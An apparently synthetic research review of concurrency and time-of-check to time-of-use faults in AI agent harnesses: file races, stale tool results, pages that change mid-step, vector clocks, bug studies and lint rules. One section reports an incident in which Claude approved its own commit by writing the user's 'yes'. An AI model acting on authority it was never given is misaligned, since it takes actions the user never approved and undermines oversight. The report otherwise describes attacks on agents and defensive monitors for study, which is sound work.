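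Dean and Hu then proposed a defence that no longer assumes the attacker wins every race. The program repeats the pair of requests *k* more times and confirms that each `open` reached the same file. The attacker has to swap files between every two requests, and so must win 2*k* + 1 races. If each race is independent and the attacker wins it with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*^(2*k*+1).

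In Dean and Hu's tests against the unprotected pair of requests, the attack succeeded 14 times in a million on a single-processor FreeBSD machine and 117,573 times in a million on a two-processor Solaris machine. When *k* is 7, the attacker must win fifteen races. If the attacker wins one race in ten, the chance of winning all fifteen is 10^−15. Dean and Hu suggested that *k* = 7 was adequate for most purposes, and advised adding random delays so that an attacker couldn't synchronize with the program.

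A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, a reply with the same main title, broke the defence at *k* = 7. Their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. They had found ways to make each race easy:

- They gave the program a path that ran through a maze of nested folders. The operating system had to fetch some of these from disk, which suspended the program in the middle of each request and gave the attacker time to swap the files.
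- Unix records when a program last followed a link. By watching that record, the attacker could tell when each request had begun, so random delays didn't help.

If the attacker wins each race with probability 0.99, the chance of winning fifteen in a row is 86 per cent. With *k* = 100, the attack succeeded in 22 of 100 trials on Linux, 83 on Solaris and 100 on FreeBSD. Randomizing the order of the requests made little difference. With larger mazes, Borisov and colleagues succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux even at *k* = 1,000.

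Repeating a check therefore protects well against accidents but poorly against an attacker who can lengthen the interval between check and use and see when it begins. Wei and Pu, in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, observe that these attacks had long been considered "low risk" because they seemed unlikely to succeed, which is the same reasoning that failed here. Borisov and colleagues recommend removing the interval by letting the operating system check permission as it opens the file. The program starts a helper process with only the user's privileges, which opens the file and passes back the descriptor.

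### Two tool calls with a model in between

The vulnerable pair of requests took about three microseconds on Borisov and colleagues' Linux machine. An agent takes seconds between two tool calls because it has to send the first result to a model and wait for the model to write the next call.

Few researchers had studied this gap until recently. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two on TOCTOU. It relates them to work on permissions that outlast the task they were meant for, and describes the common fault as authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". A person's approval can go out of date just as a file's contents can.

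In *Mind the Gap*, the earlier of the two papers, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the test environment that Edelman and colleagues later used. They removed prompt-injection tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls, and they labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

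They then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| State integrity monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor stops the agent if it is about to complete a pair | The monitor caught 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of vulnerable plans made by the agent |
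| Tool fusing | One combined tool replaces a risky pair | The average gap between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three together | | Executed trajectories containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds |

The rewriter might turn "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" into a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. Rewriting requests changed few plans, probably because AgentDojo's requests are already explicit about what to do. Rewriting also can't make two tools run as a single operation.

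The monitor missed most cases because it judged each pair only from the tools' descriptions, while the human labellers also considered the user's request and the agent's plan. It scored 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's plans, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In 56 of the 66 tasks (85 per cent), the reference solution leaves room for a harmful change. The 12 per cent can't be a remeasurement of that figure, because it is a share of executed trajectories, the sequences of calls that the agent ran. Lilienthal and Hong don't give the denominator for the 12 per cent or explain how they decided that a trajectory contained a vulnerability.

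The 12 per cent may count the monitor's alarms. If the monitor caught 14 per cent of about 56 vulnerable plans, it caught eight, which is 12 per cent of 66. The fall to 8 per cent would then mean five alarms instead of eight, from a monitor that misses about six in seven vulnerable plans. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, but without a stated method the figure is weak evidence that the combination made agents safer.

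The timing results have a different weakness, which is that the fused tool seems to have run too late to update the information behind the model's decision. Lilienthal and Hong timed tool fusing alone in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, and found a similar reduction when they combined all three defences across the 66 tasks. Judging by their logs, one task required the agent to find the channel where Alice had asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent listed the channels, read four of them, chose one and wrote the reply. The monitor detected a risky pair only after that, and substituted a tool that lists the channels again and sends the message. The two calls inside that tool are 0.07 seconds apart, but the model had chosen the channel and written the reply from an earlier reading. A second listing would help only if the tool compared it with the first and stopped if they differed,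 and the paper doesn't describe such a comparison.

The paper also reports no run in which anyone changed the data between the two calls. It shows that agents often leave a gap in which the data could change, but it doesn't measure how often an agent then does something wrong.

### Pages that change while the agent thinks

A web page can change within a single step, after the agent looks at it but before the agent clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page. An advertisement loads late and covers the place where the agent intends to click, so the click opens the advertisement.

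Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites, including Amazon and Yahoo Finance. The cases covered three kinds of change:

- **Layout:** a pop-up or rotating advertisement takes the place of the intended target.
- **Data:** a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent, which may pay at most $600, has decided to buy.
- **Expiry:** a one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

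All ten agents failed every data and expiry case, and seven also failed every layout case. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) identify a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. If the button moves, the click still lands on it, and if the button disappears, the action usually fails harmlessly. Like a file descriptor, this kind of reference keeps pointing to the same object, but it doesn't protect the agent from a price change beside the same "Buy" button.

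The results show that these agents don't reliably notice a change before acting. The purpose-built pages changed on fixed schedules designed to expose the fault, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary browsing goes wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then added a defence to OpenAI's sample browser agent. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as failed if the fault appeared in any run. Without a defence, every case failed. Adding a warning about page updates to the system prompt made no measurable difference, because the agent still acted on its old observation.

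Their own defence records changes to the page's structure and layout while the model plans. If the record is empty just before the action, the harness goes ahead. Otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user. With this check, none of the 14 cases failed, and it added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

Cancelling an action doesn't complete the task. If the password has expired, the user still isn't logged in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as refreshed advertisements, can cause unnecessary pauses, and they don't report how many tasks the protected agent completed.

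Sometimes the harness can correct the action instead of cancelling it. In a test from *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026), an agent had to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds it always missed, because it aimed at the balloon's original position. When the controller substituted the latest observed position just before the click, success rose from 0 to 100 per cent, although the model took just as long to respond.

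This works when only a detail of the action has changed, but if a trading signal reverses, the agent has to make a new decision. Chen and Wang also distinguish stale actions, for which newer information was available in time, from actions invalidated by a change after the controller has committed to them. A newer observation can't help in the second case because the controller can no longer revise the action.

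### How quickly a result goes stale

A simple calculation shows how much the length of the gap matters. Suppose other people change a file once a minute on average, at random moments unrelated to what the agent is doing. The chance of at least one change within *w* seconds is

P = 1 − exp(−*w*/60)

The table applies this formula to several gaps from this report, and also to a file that changes once an hour, with 3,600 in place of 60. For the gap between screenshot and action, it uses an average that *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

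| Time from reading to acting | Example | Changes once a minute | Changes once an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | Fused Slack tools | 0.12% | 0.002% |
| 1.70 seconds | Separate Slack tools | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| 6.51 seconds | Screenshot to action on OSWorld | 10% | 0.2% |
| 4 minutes | The test run described earlier | 98% | 6% |
| 20 minutes | A slow background job | Over 99.99% | 28% |

Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent makes 50 such pairs of calls, the chance that a change falls into at least one gap is 76 per cent with gaps of 1.70 seconds and 6 per cent with gaps of 0.07 seconds. Fusing the two tools is therefore worthwhile when both are fast, if the fused tool acts on what it has just read.

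Fusing two tools into one call can't help when the first tool is slow. Suppose an agent deploys a program if its tests pass, and the tests take four minutes. Fusing the test and deployment tools removes the roughly 1.70 seconds the model would take to read the result and write the next call. But the tests still run on code loaded near the start, so the chance that the code changes before deployment stays at about 98 per cent.

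As with the MCP timestamps described earlier, a result's delivery time doesn't show its age. Its age is the time from when the tool reads the data to when the agent acts, including any time a person spends considering an approval.

The formula also assumes that the changes are independent of the agent. In an asynchronous harness, the agent often edits files while a job is running, because running the job in the background lets the agent keep working. Its own edits may then be the most likely reason the job's result is out of date, for example when one subagent cleans up code that another has just tested. The harness should catch these edits more easily than an outsider's, because they usually pass through its tools.

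### Not every change matters

A stale result can still support the right action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to promote a data snapshot after reading that it has passed validation. The promotion is still safe if someone then adds an audit note to the record, but not if someone changes the validation to "failed". Either change would advance the record's version number, so the number alone can't distinguish them.

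If there is one change a minute on average and only a fraction *q* of changes are harmful, the chance of a harmful one within *w* seconds is 1 − exp(−*qw*/60). For a 20-minute job, the risk is 86 per cent if one change in ten is harmful, compared with near certainty if every change is.

Zheng and colleagues tested something similar on a real database. Sixteen simulated writers made changes at random moments while agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. When a tenth of the writers' changes were harmless, a change occurred during the pause in 74 per cent of attempts, and agents that wrote without checking made an unsafe write in 66.0 per cent. When half were harmless, a change still occurred during the pause in 72 per cent of attempts, but unsafe writes fell to 38.5 per cent. The formula predicts roughly 70 and 47 per cent for these two cases, so it correctly predicts a drop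 but overstates how often writes are unsafe.

Models are also less likely to repeat a blocked action when they are told exactly what changed. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe actions by four small open models and varied the explanation. The models tried the action again in 48.2 per cent of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a copy of the data that might be out of date. They tried again in 1.6 per cent of cases when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that an alert alone helps much less than the corrected text.

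### When an attacker chooses the moment

The formula fails against an attacker who can time the change, because the average rate of ordinary changes is then irrelevant. If the attacker knows exactly when the agent has read the data and when it will act, even a gap of 0.07 seconds may be enough. Dean and Hu's proof describes this case.

An attacker who has to guess when to strike is less likely to succeed. Jiang and colleagues' defence leaves a gap of *w* seconds, about 0.13, between the final check and the action. They model an attacker who knows only that the model's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds. This attacker's chance of success is at most *w*/(*b* − *a*). For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6 per cent.

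In practice, the attack succeeded less often. It succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds, and in 3 when the page changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. Without the final check, the attacker could have changed the page at almost any time during planning.

In the same model, an attacker can choose a moment that always works once the gap is at least as long as their uncertainty about its timing. This makes slow tools especially exposed. For example, five seconds of uncertainty does not protect a job that takes 20 minutes.

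Jiang and colleagues argue that the remaining gap is impractical to exploit because a page can't observe how long the model will plan. Their trials didn't include an attacker who receives a signal just before the action, as Borisov and colleagues' attacker did from the record of link accesses. A web page might get such a signal when the agent moves the pointer over a button before clicking it, since the page's scripts can react to that movement. An attacker who runs the server behind a slow tool could decide how long the call takes. None of these studies tested either attack, so the rates of 0.2 and 0.3 per cent apply only to an attacker who guesses the timing.

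## Which known kinds of concurrency bug are these?

Many of the failures described so far have counterparts in ordinary concurrent software, which researchers have studied since the 1960s. Knowing the class of a bug helps a developer choose a repair. If another operation can come between two steps that belong together, the program must run them as a single step. If an operation can start too early, the program must make it wait. Neither repair helps when events happen in the right order but the model attributes text to the wrong source.

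### Ordering events without a clock

A harness can't safely order events by clock time, because its tools may run on machines whose clocks disagree. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that needs no clock, called happens-before. One event happens before another in any of these cases:

- Both occur in the same component, and the first comes earlier.
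- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, meaning that no message could have carried influence from one to the other. They can be concurrent even if hours separate them.

Vector clocks, which Fidge and Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, record this order. Each component keeps one counter for every component in the system. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches all its counters to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises any counter that is lower than the corresponding one in the message to match it.

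In the earlier example of two price lookups, the components are the harness, tool A (the widget lookup) and tool B (the gadget lookup). Each stamp lists their counters in that order, and every counter starts at zero.

| Event | How the counters change | Stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Harness sends the call to A | Harness adds one to its own counter | (1,0,0) |
| A receives the call | A copies the harness's 1 and adds one to its own counter | (1,1,0) |
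| A finishes and sends its result | A adds one | (1,2,0) |
| Harness sends the call to B | Harness adds one, having heard nothing from A | (2,0,0) |
| B receives the call | B copies the harness's 2 and adds one to its own counter | (2,0,1) |
| B finishes and sends its result | B adds one | (2,0,2) |

One event happens before another exactly when none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. A's completion, (1,2,0), has the higher second counter, while B's, (2,0,2), has the higher first and third, so the completions are concurrent. Either result can arrive first, so the order of arrival doesn't show which lookup the harness requested first. The stamps' first counters do show this, because A's call was the harness's event 1 and B's was its event 2.

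If B's result arrives first, the harness's counters go from (2,0,0) to (3,0,2) and then to (4,2,2). If A's arrives first, they go to (3,2,0) and then to the same (4,2,2). If the harness had instead waited for A's result before calling B, B's completion would have the stamp (3,2,2). That dominates A's stamp of (1,2,0), so A's completion would have happened before B's.

Lamport's original clock used a single number, which can't show whether two events were concurrent or one came before the other. It would stamp the two concurrent completions 3 and 4, as though A's had come first.

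Vector clocks track only the dependencies that pass through messages carrying them. Lamport gave the example of a person who enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The call connects the requests, but the computers have no record of it. Agents' tools often communicate through files in a similar way. If tool A edits a file and tool B then reads it, B's result depends on A's, but their timestamps make them look concurrent. The order given by vector clocks also can't show which result a model relied on, since everything already in the model's context could have influenced its next call.

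### Atomicity and order violations

A data race occurs when two operations use the same data, at least one changes it, and neither happens before the other. This definition covers where timing could matter but not what the programmer intended, so studies of real bugs also classify them by the intention they break. In an atomicity violation, another operation interrupts steps that should have run as one unit. In an order violation, two operations happen in an order the programmer assumed was impossible.

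*Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs in MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Thirty-one were deadlocks, in which threads wait for one another forever. The other 74 included 51 atomicity violations and 24 order violations. Three bugs were both, and only two were neither.

In one of the MySQL bugs, a thread checked that a pointer was set and then used it, but another thread could clear the pointer in between. The Unix file race described earlier has the same form. In a Mozilla bug, a new thread could read a variable before the parent thread had set it. The adapter for the Agent Client Protocol had the same kind of bug, because its hook looked for a callback that didn't exist yet.

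Ninety-six per cent of the 105 bugs needed a particular order between only two threads, and two thirds of the non-deadlock bugs involved a single variable. Even so, developers fixed 73 per cent of the non-deadlock bugs without adding or changing a lock. A lock stops two operations from overlapping but usually doesn't decide which goes first, so it can't by itself repair an order violation.

Single-threaded programs can have these bugs too. Node.js runs a program's JavaScript on one thread and finishes each callback before starting the next, but a task that waits for a file or a network reply must continue in a later callback, and other callbacks can run in between. Wang, Dou and colleagues studied 57 bugs of this kind (*A Comprehensive Study on Real World Concurrency Bugs in Node.js*, 2017) and found that two thirds were atomicity violations, close to the share Lu and colleagues found in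 multithreaded programs. Wang and colleagues note that Node.js lacks locks and transactions, so programmers have no easy way to mark a group of steps as a unit.

A harness could break the settle-once rule in this way:

```
when a result arrives for a call:
    if the call is not settled:
        wait until the result is saved
        mark the call as settled
```

Suppose the user presses Stop and the harness starts saving a stand-in result. While it waits for the disk, the real output arrives. The call isn't marked as settled yet, so the harness saves a second result. Marking the call as settled before saving prevents this on a single thread, because no other callback can run between the check and the mark. The harness would then have to handle a failed save, which would leave a settled call without a result.

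*A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2026) applies the classical terms to agents that work from screenshots, audio or other sensor data. It uses "data race" for cases where the environment changes after the agent has captured it, so the planned action no longer fits. It uses "atomicity violation" for cases where the agent acts and then captures the environment before it has settled. For example, a web agent might click a link and take a screenshot before the page has finished loading.

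### Anomalies among agents that share data

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, builds the gap between an agent's reading and acting into a formal model. Each operation reads shared data, spends time generating, and then writes. Khan defines four anomalies precisely enough for a program to check:

- **Stale generation:** one agent reads a value, another agent writes a different value, and then the first agent writes. In symbols, *read*₁ < *write*₂ < *write*₁. Khan's example is a booking agent that reads 14 June as a trip's date and books it, although the user changed the date to 21 June while the agent was generating its request.
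- **Phantom tool:** an agent chooses a tool that is available when it reads the list of tools but has disappeared by the time it makes the call.
- **Causal cascade:** the system cancels an operation and undoes its writes, but another operation that relied on those writes remains in force.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent issues two or more writes in one order, and the system carries them out in another.

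Khan presents these bugs as related to known database anomalies and claims no new theory of concurrency. Stale generation is the time-of-check to time-of-use fault described in the previous section. The phantom tool is the least familiar, since classical database theory has no changing list of capabilities. Agents also make some old faults harder to repair, because a sent email can't be undone the way a database write can.

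#### Effects out of order in `ToolNode`

Khan found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of steps. Its `ToolNode` runs all the tool calls in a model's reply concurrently. Khan gave models a task with five tools that had to run in order, from creating a database to sending it live traffic. When a model requested all five in one reply, the fastest tool took effect first, and traffic could go to a database that didn't exist yet.

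How often this happened depended on the model. GPT-4o mini put several calls in one reply in all 30 of its turns, and the calls took effect out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 grouped calls in three of its 30 turns, and the calls took effect out of order in two of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call at a time, so its calls stayed in order. The reordering disappeared when Khan gave every tool the same delay. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the counts show that the component allows the fault, but not how often it occurs in real use.

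The conversation showed no sign of the problem, because in all 33 turns with grouped calls, `ToolNode` returned the results in the order the model had requested them. Storing results in call order helps a model match them correctly, as in the example of the swapped prices, but here it also hid the order in which the tools had changed the outside world. A developer who checked only the conversation would see the database created before the traffic arrived.

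#### Lost updates in shared data

In a lost update, one write silently replaces another that should have survived. *Position* (Yang, Li et al., 2026), which argues that multi-agent systems need concurrency control, gives the example of two agents editing different functions in one file. Both start from the same version, and the agent that saves last erases the other's work.

Khan reproduced a loss of this general kind from deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance. In May 2026, a user had reported that a to-do list vanished when the agent finished working. A later step had sent an empty value for the list, which replaced the existing items because LangGraph's default rule keeps only the last value written. Khan ran the same sequence with two to-do items and lost both, but they survived under a rule that merges updates. The project's first fix then conflicted with another component that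 had declared the same list with a different type. Undoing the fix would remove that conflict but bring back the loss.

Khan classes this as a lost update, but it differs from Yang and colleagues' example because the empty value came from a later step, not from an agent working at the same time. The failure also occurs on every run of Khan's reproduction, so it is better evidence of an unsafe default than of a race.

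In Khan's test of Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory, the agents' updates did overlap. In each of six rounds, four agents read a shared plan and added a step at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error, as would happen if only one agent's addition survived each round. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

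Khan also tested how often a stale read changes what an agent does. The test took cases in which an agent had read shared data too early and asked the model again with the current value. An agent reviewing a document changed its decision in all 43 cases, and one resolving support tickets changed its decision in 18 of 33. An agent writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read made no changes in 100 cases. Counting stale reads would therefore overstate the number of wrong actions.

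### Classifying the failures

Joshi sorts the failures in the catalogue by cause instead of timing. Of the six classes, "loose state" is the closest to concurrency. It covers a counter, clock, queue or id that the harness keeps in several places, matches by position or fails to reset. "Borrowed authority" covers a turn, file, link or agent that acts with rights the person didn't give it. "Untrue text" means that the harness gives the model or the person false information. The remaining classes are for differences in how two components interpret the same thing, cases that no rule covers, and tests that can't fail. Joshi calls the scheme a reading aid, not a proven taxonomy.

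The table combines these classes with the classical ones. Joshi didn't classify most of these incidents, so the table matches them using Joshi's definitions. The classical labels can overlap. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) points out that the same data race can correctly count as a missing lock or as a violated order.

| Failure | Part of the origin label lost | Class | Agent example | Visible symptom |
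|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness matches results by position | Call | Order violation; loose state | Swapped widget and gadget prices | Two plausible but wrong results |
| Cancelled request leaves its response in a queue | Call | Atomicity violation; loose state | ChatGPT's shared connections in March 2023 | Usually an error, sometimes another person's data |
| Two open requests share a number | Call | Race condition on a shared map; loose state | MCP servers that used one transport for several clients | One client receives another's response |
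| Result arrives before its callback exists | Call | Order violation | The Agent Client Protocol adapter's early hook | A missing update |
| Source changes before the agent acts | Time | Atomicity violation (TOCTOU); stale generation | Deployment based on an old test run | An action that suits an earlier state |
| One agent overwrites another's work | Time | Atomicity violation (lost update) | Letta's shared memory | Missing entries, with no error |
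| Parallel calls take effect out of order | Time | Order violation; tool-effect reordering | LangGraph's `ToolNode` | None in the conversation |
| Harness reports an outcome too early | Time | Order violation; untrue text | A command that finished after Joshi's harness recorded it as aborted | The record contradicts what the command did |
| Summary passes for a program's own output | Producer | No concurrency class | A subagent's report taken for test output | A claim treated as evidence |
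| Notice counts as consent | Authority | No concurrency class; borrowed authority | Claude approving its own commit | An action the user never approved |

The failures that match a classical class of concurrency bug all lose track of which call produced a result, or when. Both facts concern how events relate to one another, so events happening in an unexpected order can corrupt them. Who produced a text and whose authority it carries don't depend on when it arrives.

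### Failures that no reordering explains

In nathell's case, Claude approved its own commit by writing the "yes" that should have come from the user. The incident could be called an order violation, since Claude's question assumed that the user's answer would come next and the notice arrived instead. But no ordering of the session's events contains a "yes" from nathell, so vector clocks would have timestamped every event correctly without preventing the approval.

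This mistake doesn't require unlucky timing. If a harness sends notices in the user's role, every notice is formally a user message, whenever it arrives. The model can mistake a notice for approval only while a question is open, but that is normal when an agent has stopped to ask and its background work is still running. Holding the notice until the user replies would avoid this collision, but the notice would still have the wrong role.

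Security research offers a closer match in the confused deputy, a program that uses one party's authority to carry out a request from someone else. The tests Joshi recommends differ in the same way. For loose state, Joshi suggests using a fake clock, counting requests, and killing and restarting the harness. The test for borrowed authority doesn't involve time. It plants an input designed to widen the agent's rights and checks that nothing changes.

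Other losses don't depend on timing either. The headers in OpenAI's Harmony format omit call ids even when only one tool runs. Claude Code shortens long commands in its notices no matter when the commands finish. When a model invents output for a cancelled call, concurrency may have caused the result to go missing, but it didn't cause the model to invent one. A developer can often distinguish a race from a loss that doesn't depend on timing by running the same calls in several orders. A race appears in only some orders, while a field that the format lacks is missing in all of them.

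Khan acknowledges that a record of reads and writes can't always distinguish a value an agent made up from one that another agent read too early. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know what the model had in its context when it wrote the value.

### How often concurrency is the cause

Recent studies of bugs in agent software rarely name concurrency as the cause.

| Study | Sample | Bugs or issues put down to concurrency |
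|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* | 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks | 6 (1.5%) |
| Li and colleagues | 158 bugs from 34 multi-modal agents | 1 (0.6%) |
| Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* | 944 issues from 21 multi-agent projects | At most 40 (4.2%) |
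| Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail* | 1,268 posts and code samples | No such category |

The upper limit for the study by Rehman and colleagues follows from its other counts. Concurrency is one of ten types of orchestration and execution issue, and the second most common type has 40 cases.

Five of the six concurrency faults that Zhang and colleagues found were in AutoGen, a framework for agents that communicate by messages. In one, the code didn't wait for a function that saved the agent's state, so writes happened out of order. These counts depend heavily on how the researchers drew their categories. Zhang and colleagues put 16 other bugs in a category for orchestration faults, which they define to include poor coordination of concurrent components. Counting all 16 as concurrency faults would raise the share of concurrency faults to 5.4 per cent. Rehman and colleagues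 put a case in which parallel agents' updates went missing in their memory and state category, and Li and colleagues count the mishandling of moving objects as an overlooked corner case.

Other schemes have no separate category for concurrency bugs. Islam and colleagues use eleven bug types, and a race would probably count as a logic bug. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), a system for reproducing harness bugs, uses six broad categories, one of which is used to exclude failures that also occur in conventional software, so an ordinary race could be left out of the sample. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) counts symptoms, including nine hangs, seven in Codex and two in Gemini CLI. A lost completion could cause a hang, but so could many other faults.

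All these samples also include only problems that somebody noticed and reported. Timing faults are hard to reproduce, and some, like the reordering in `ToolNode`, leave a normal-looking conversation. The data also predate several of the background features described earlier, since Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting in August 2025 and Rehman and colleagues in November 2025. The low shares therefore show that developers seldom diagnosed concurrency bugs in the agent software of 2025, but they don't establish that such bugs are rare in today's harnesses.

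Yang and colleagues reach a very different estimate by reinterpreting earlier studies. For example, they attribute to concurrency the 36.9 per cent of failures that the MAST study attributed to misalignment between agents. But misalignment can also have causes unrelated to timing, such as an agent ignoring another agent's message. Khan's results also count against that reading. Khan converted 600 of MAST's 1,242 published recordings into reads and writes and found no stale generation in any of them, which puts the rate for recordings of this kind below about 0.6 per cent. But few of those recordings contained the shared, changeable data that the anomaly requires, and Khan couldn't convert the rest.

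Stale generation can be common where agents share data. Khan ran six scenarios modelled on public example code, 100 times each. Stale generation appeared in 90 of the 100 runs of the one scenario with a shared workspace and in none of the other 500. These rates are for one model under one schedule. Khan also searched GitHub and found 34 outside projects that mentioned LangGraph's error for two steps writing the same value at once. Searching for that error can't find the silent version of the fault, which produces no error.

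Most of the failures in this report have no published frequency. None of these studies counts results attached to the wrong call, late results that nobody receives, or notices that a model treats as consent. The nearest figure for lost authority comes from Rehman and colleagues, who report six issues in which a system stored messages under the wrong role. In their example, AutoGen recorded a user's messages as the assistant's, which is the reverse of the mistake that makes a notice look like a message from the user.

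## What can be found by analysing the code without running it?

A timing fault may appear in only one run out of thousands, but the code that allows it is there in every run. Static analysis looks for such code without running the program. The simplest tools are lint rules, which find short suspicious patterns in seconds. The most thorough are model checkers, which try every order of events in a simplified description of a harness.

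### Lint rules for asynchronous code

In JavaScript, `await` pauses a function until some slow work ends, and other code can run during the pause. ESLint's *require-atomic-updates*, a rule in a widely used JavaScript checker, reports a function that reads a variable, pauses, and then assigns to that variable. It would catch this bug in a harness that collects tool output in one string:

```js
let transcript = "";

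async function addResult(call) {
    transcript += await runTool(call);     // reported
}
```

JavaScript reads the old value of `transcript` before it starts waiting. If two calls run at once, both start from an empty string, and whichever finishes last erases the other's output.

The rule covers only assignments, so it misses the settle-once bug from the previous section if the harness keeps its settled calls in a set:

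```js
async function settle(call, output) {
    if (!settled.has(call.id)) {
        await save(call.id, output);
        settled.add(call.id);              // not reported
    }
}
```

If the harness used `call.settled = true` instead, the rule would report it. But the rule accepts an assignment that follows a fresh read, so a developer could silence the warning by checking `call.settled` again after the save, when the harness may already have saved two results.

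The rule can also raise false alarms, because it treats an assignment to any property of an object as suspect if the code read any of that object's properties before a pause. A harness that reads `call.name`, runs the tool and then assigns the result to `call.output` would get a warning even if no other code accesses the call. The `allowProperties` option removes these warnings, but it also removes the useful one about `call.settled`. The rule isn't in ESLint's recommended set, so developers have to turn it on themselves.

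A promise is JavaScript's object for a result that isn't ready yet. typescript-eslint's *no-floating-promises* reports a statement that creates a promise and does nothing with it:

```ts
saveResult(call.id, output);                  // reported
showAsDone(call.id);
```

Here the harness shows the call as done before it has saved the result. Adding an error handler satisfies the rule but leaves the order wrong:

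```ts
saveResult(call.id, output).catch(logError);  // not reported
showAsDone(call.id);
```

The rule also accepts a promise stored in a variable or, by default, one marked `void`. It reports an unhandled array of promises, so it would catch a harness that starts several calls with `calls.map(runTool)` and doesn't wait for them.

Python has a different problem with background tasks. Its event loop keeps only a weak reference to each task, which doesn't stop Python from deleting the task to free memory. Astral's *asyncio-dangling-task (RUF006)*, a rule in the Python checker Ruff, reports code that starts a task without storing a reference to it:

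```python
asyncio.create_task(run_tool(call))                       # reported
running[call.tool] = asyncio.create_task(run_tool(call))  # not reported
```

With the first line, the model could receive a placeholder for a call that never finishes. The second line stores the task under the tool's name. If the model looks up two prices with the same tool, the second task replaces the first in `running`, leaving the first task without a reference, as in the first line. Storing tasks by a unique call id would prevent this.

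Astral's suggested fix keeps each task in a set until it finishes. This keeps the task alive but doesn't collect its return value, so a developer could follow the advice and still lose the result. The rule has found a fault in LangChain, a library for building agents. LangChain's *fix(core): prevent async task garbage collection (RUF006)* describes how the library's retry code started a task for logging and callbacks without keeping a reference, so the task could disappear silently. It cites no case in which this happened.

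### Race detectors for threads

These lint rules check one function or statement at a time, but a race can involve code in several files. A static race detector compares accesses to shared data across files. Checking every interleaving, meaning every order in which the threads' steps could mix, is impractical because there are far too many. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) calculates that checking them all for two threads of 40 instructions each would take more than 3.4 million years at a billion interleavings a second.

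RacerD, their detector for Java programs at Facebook, avoids this by summarising each method separately. For every read or write of shared data, the summary records whether the method holds a lock, which threads could run it, and whether only one thread can reach the data. RacerD then compares the accesses in pairs and reports a race if all of these are true:

- Both accesses use the same path to the data, such as `this.openCalls`.
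- Neither access is to data that only one thread can reach.
- At least one access happens without a lock.
- At least one access can run on a background thread, in parallel with other threads.
- At least one access is a write.

Suppose one method in a Java harness changes the field `openCalls` while holding a lock, and another reads it without a lock. If both methods can run on background threads, RacerD reports the two accesses as a possible data race. It no longer reports them if the second method holds a different lock from the first, because RacerD counts locks without identifying them.

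Facebook's developers resolved more than 2,500 of RacerD's reports. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in a follow-up on RacerD's theory, describe them all as data races that developers fixed. The original paper makes a weaker claim, since hundreds of the changes only added annotations about which threads run the code.

Developers fixed half of RacerD's reports within the same code change. Blackshear and colleagues make a rough guess that 20 per cent of the reports were false. Developers fixed only 70 per cent of the reports from another Facebook checker, which in theory makes no false reports, so the researchers assumed that 30 per cent of RacerD's reports also went unfixed for reasons other than being false. They knew of only three races that RacerD had missed during a large migration, all because of bugs in RacerD that they later corrected. That count excludes any races that nobody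 noticed.

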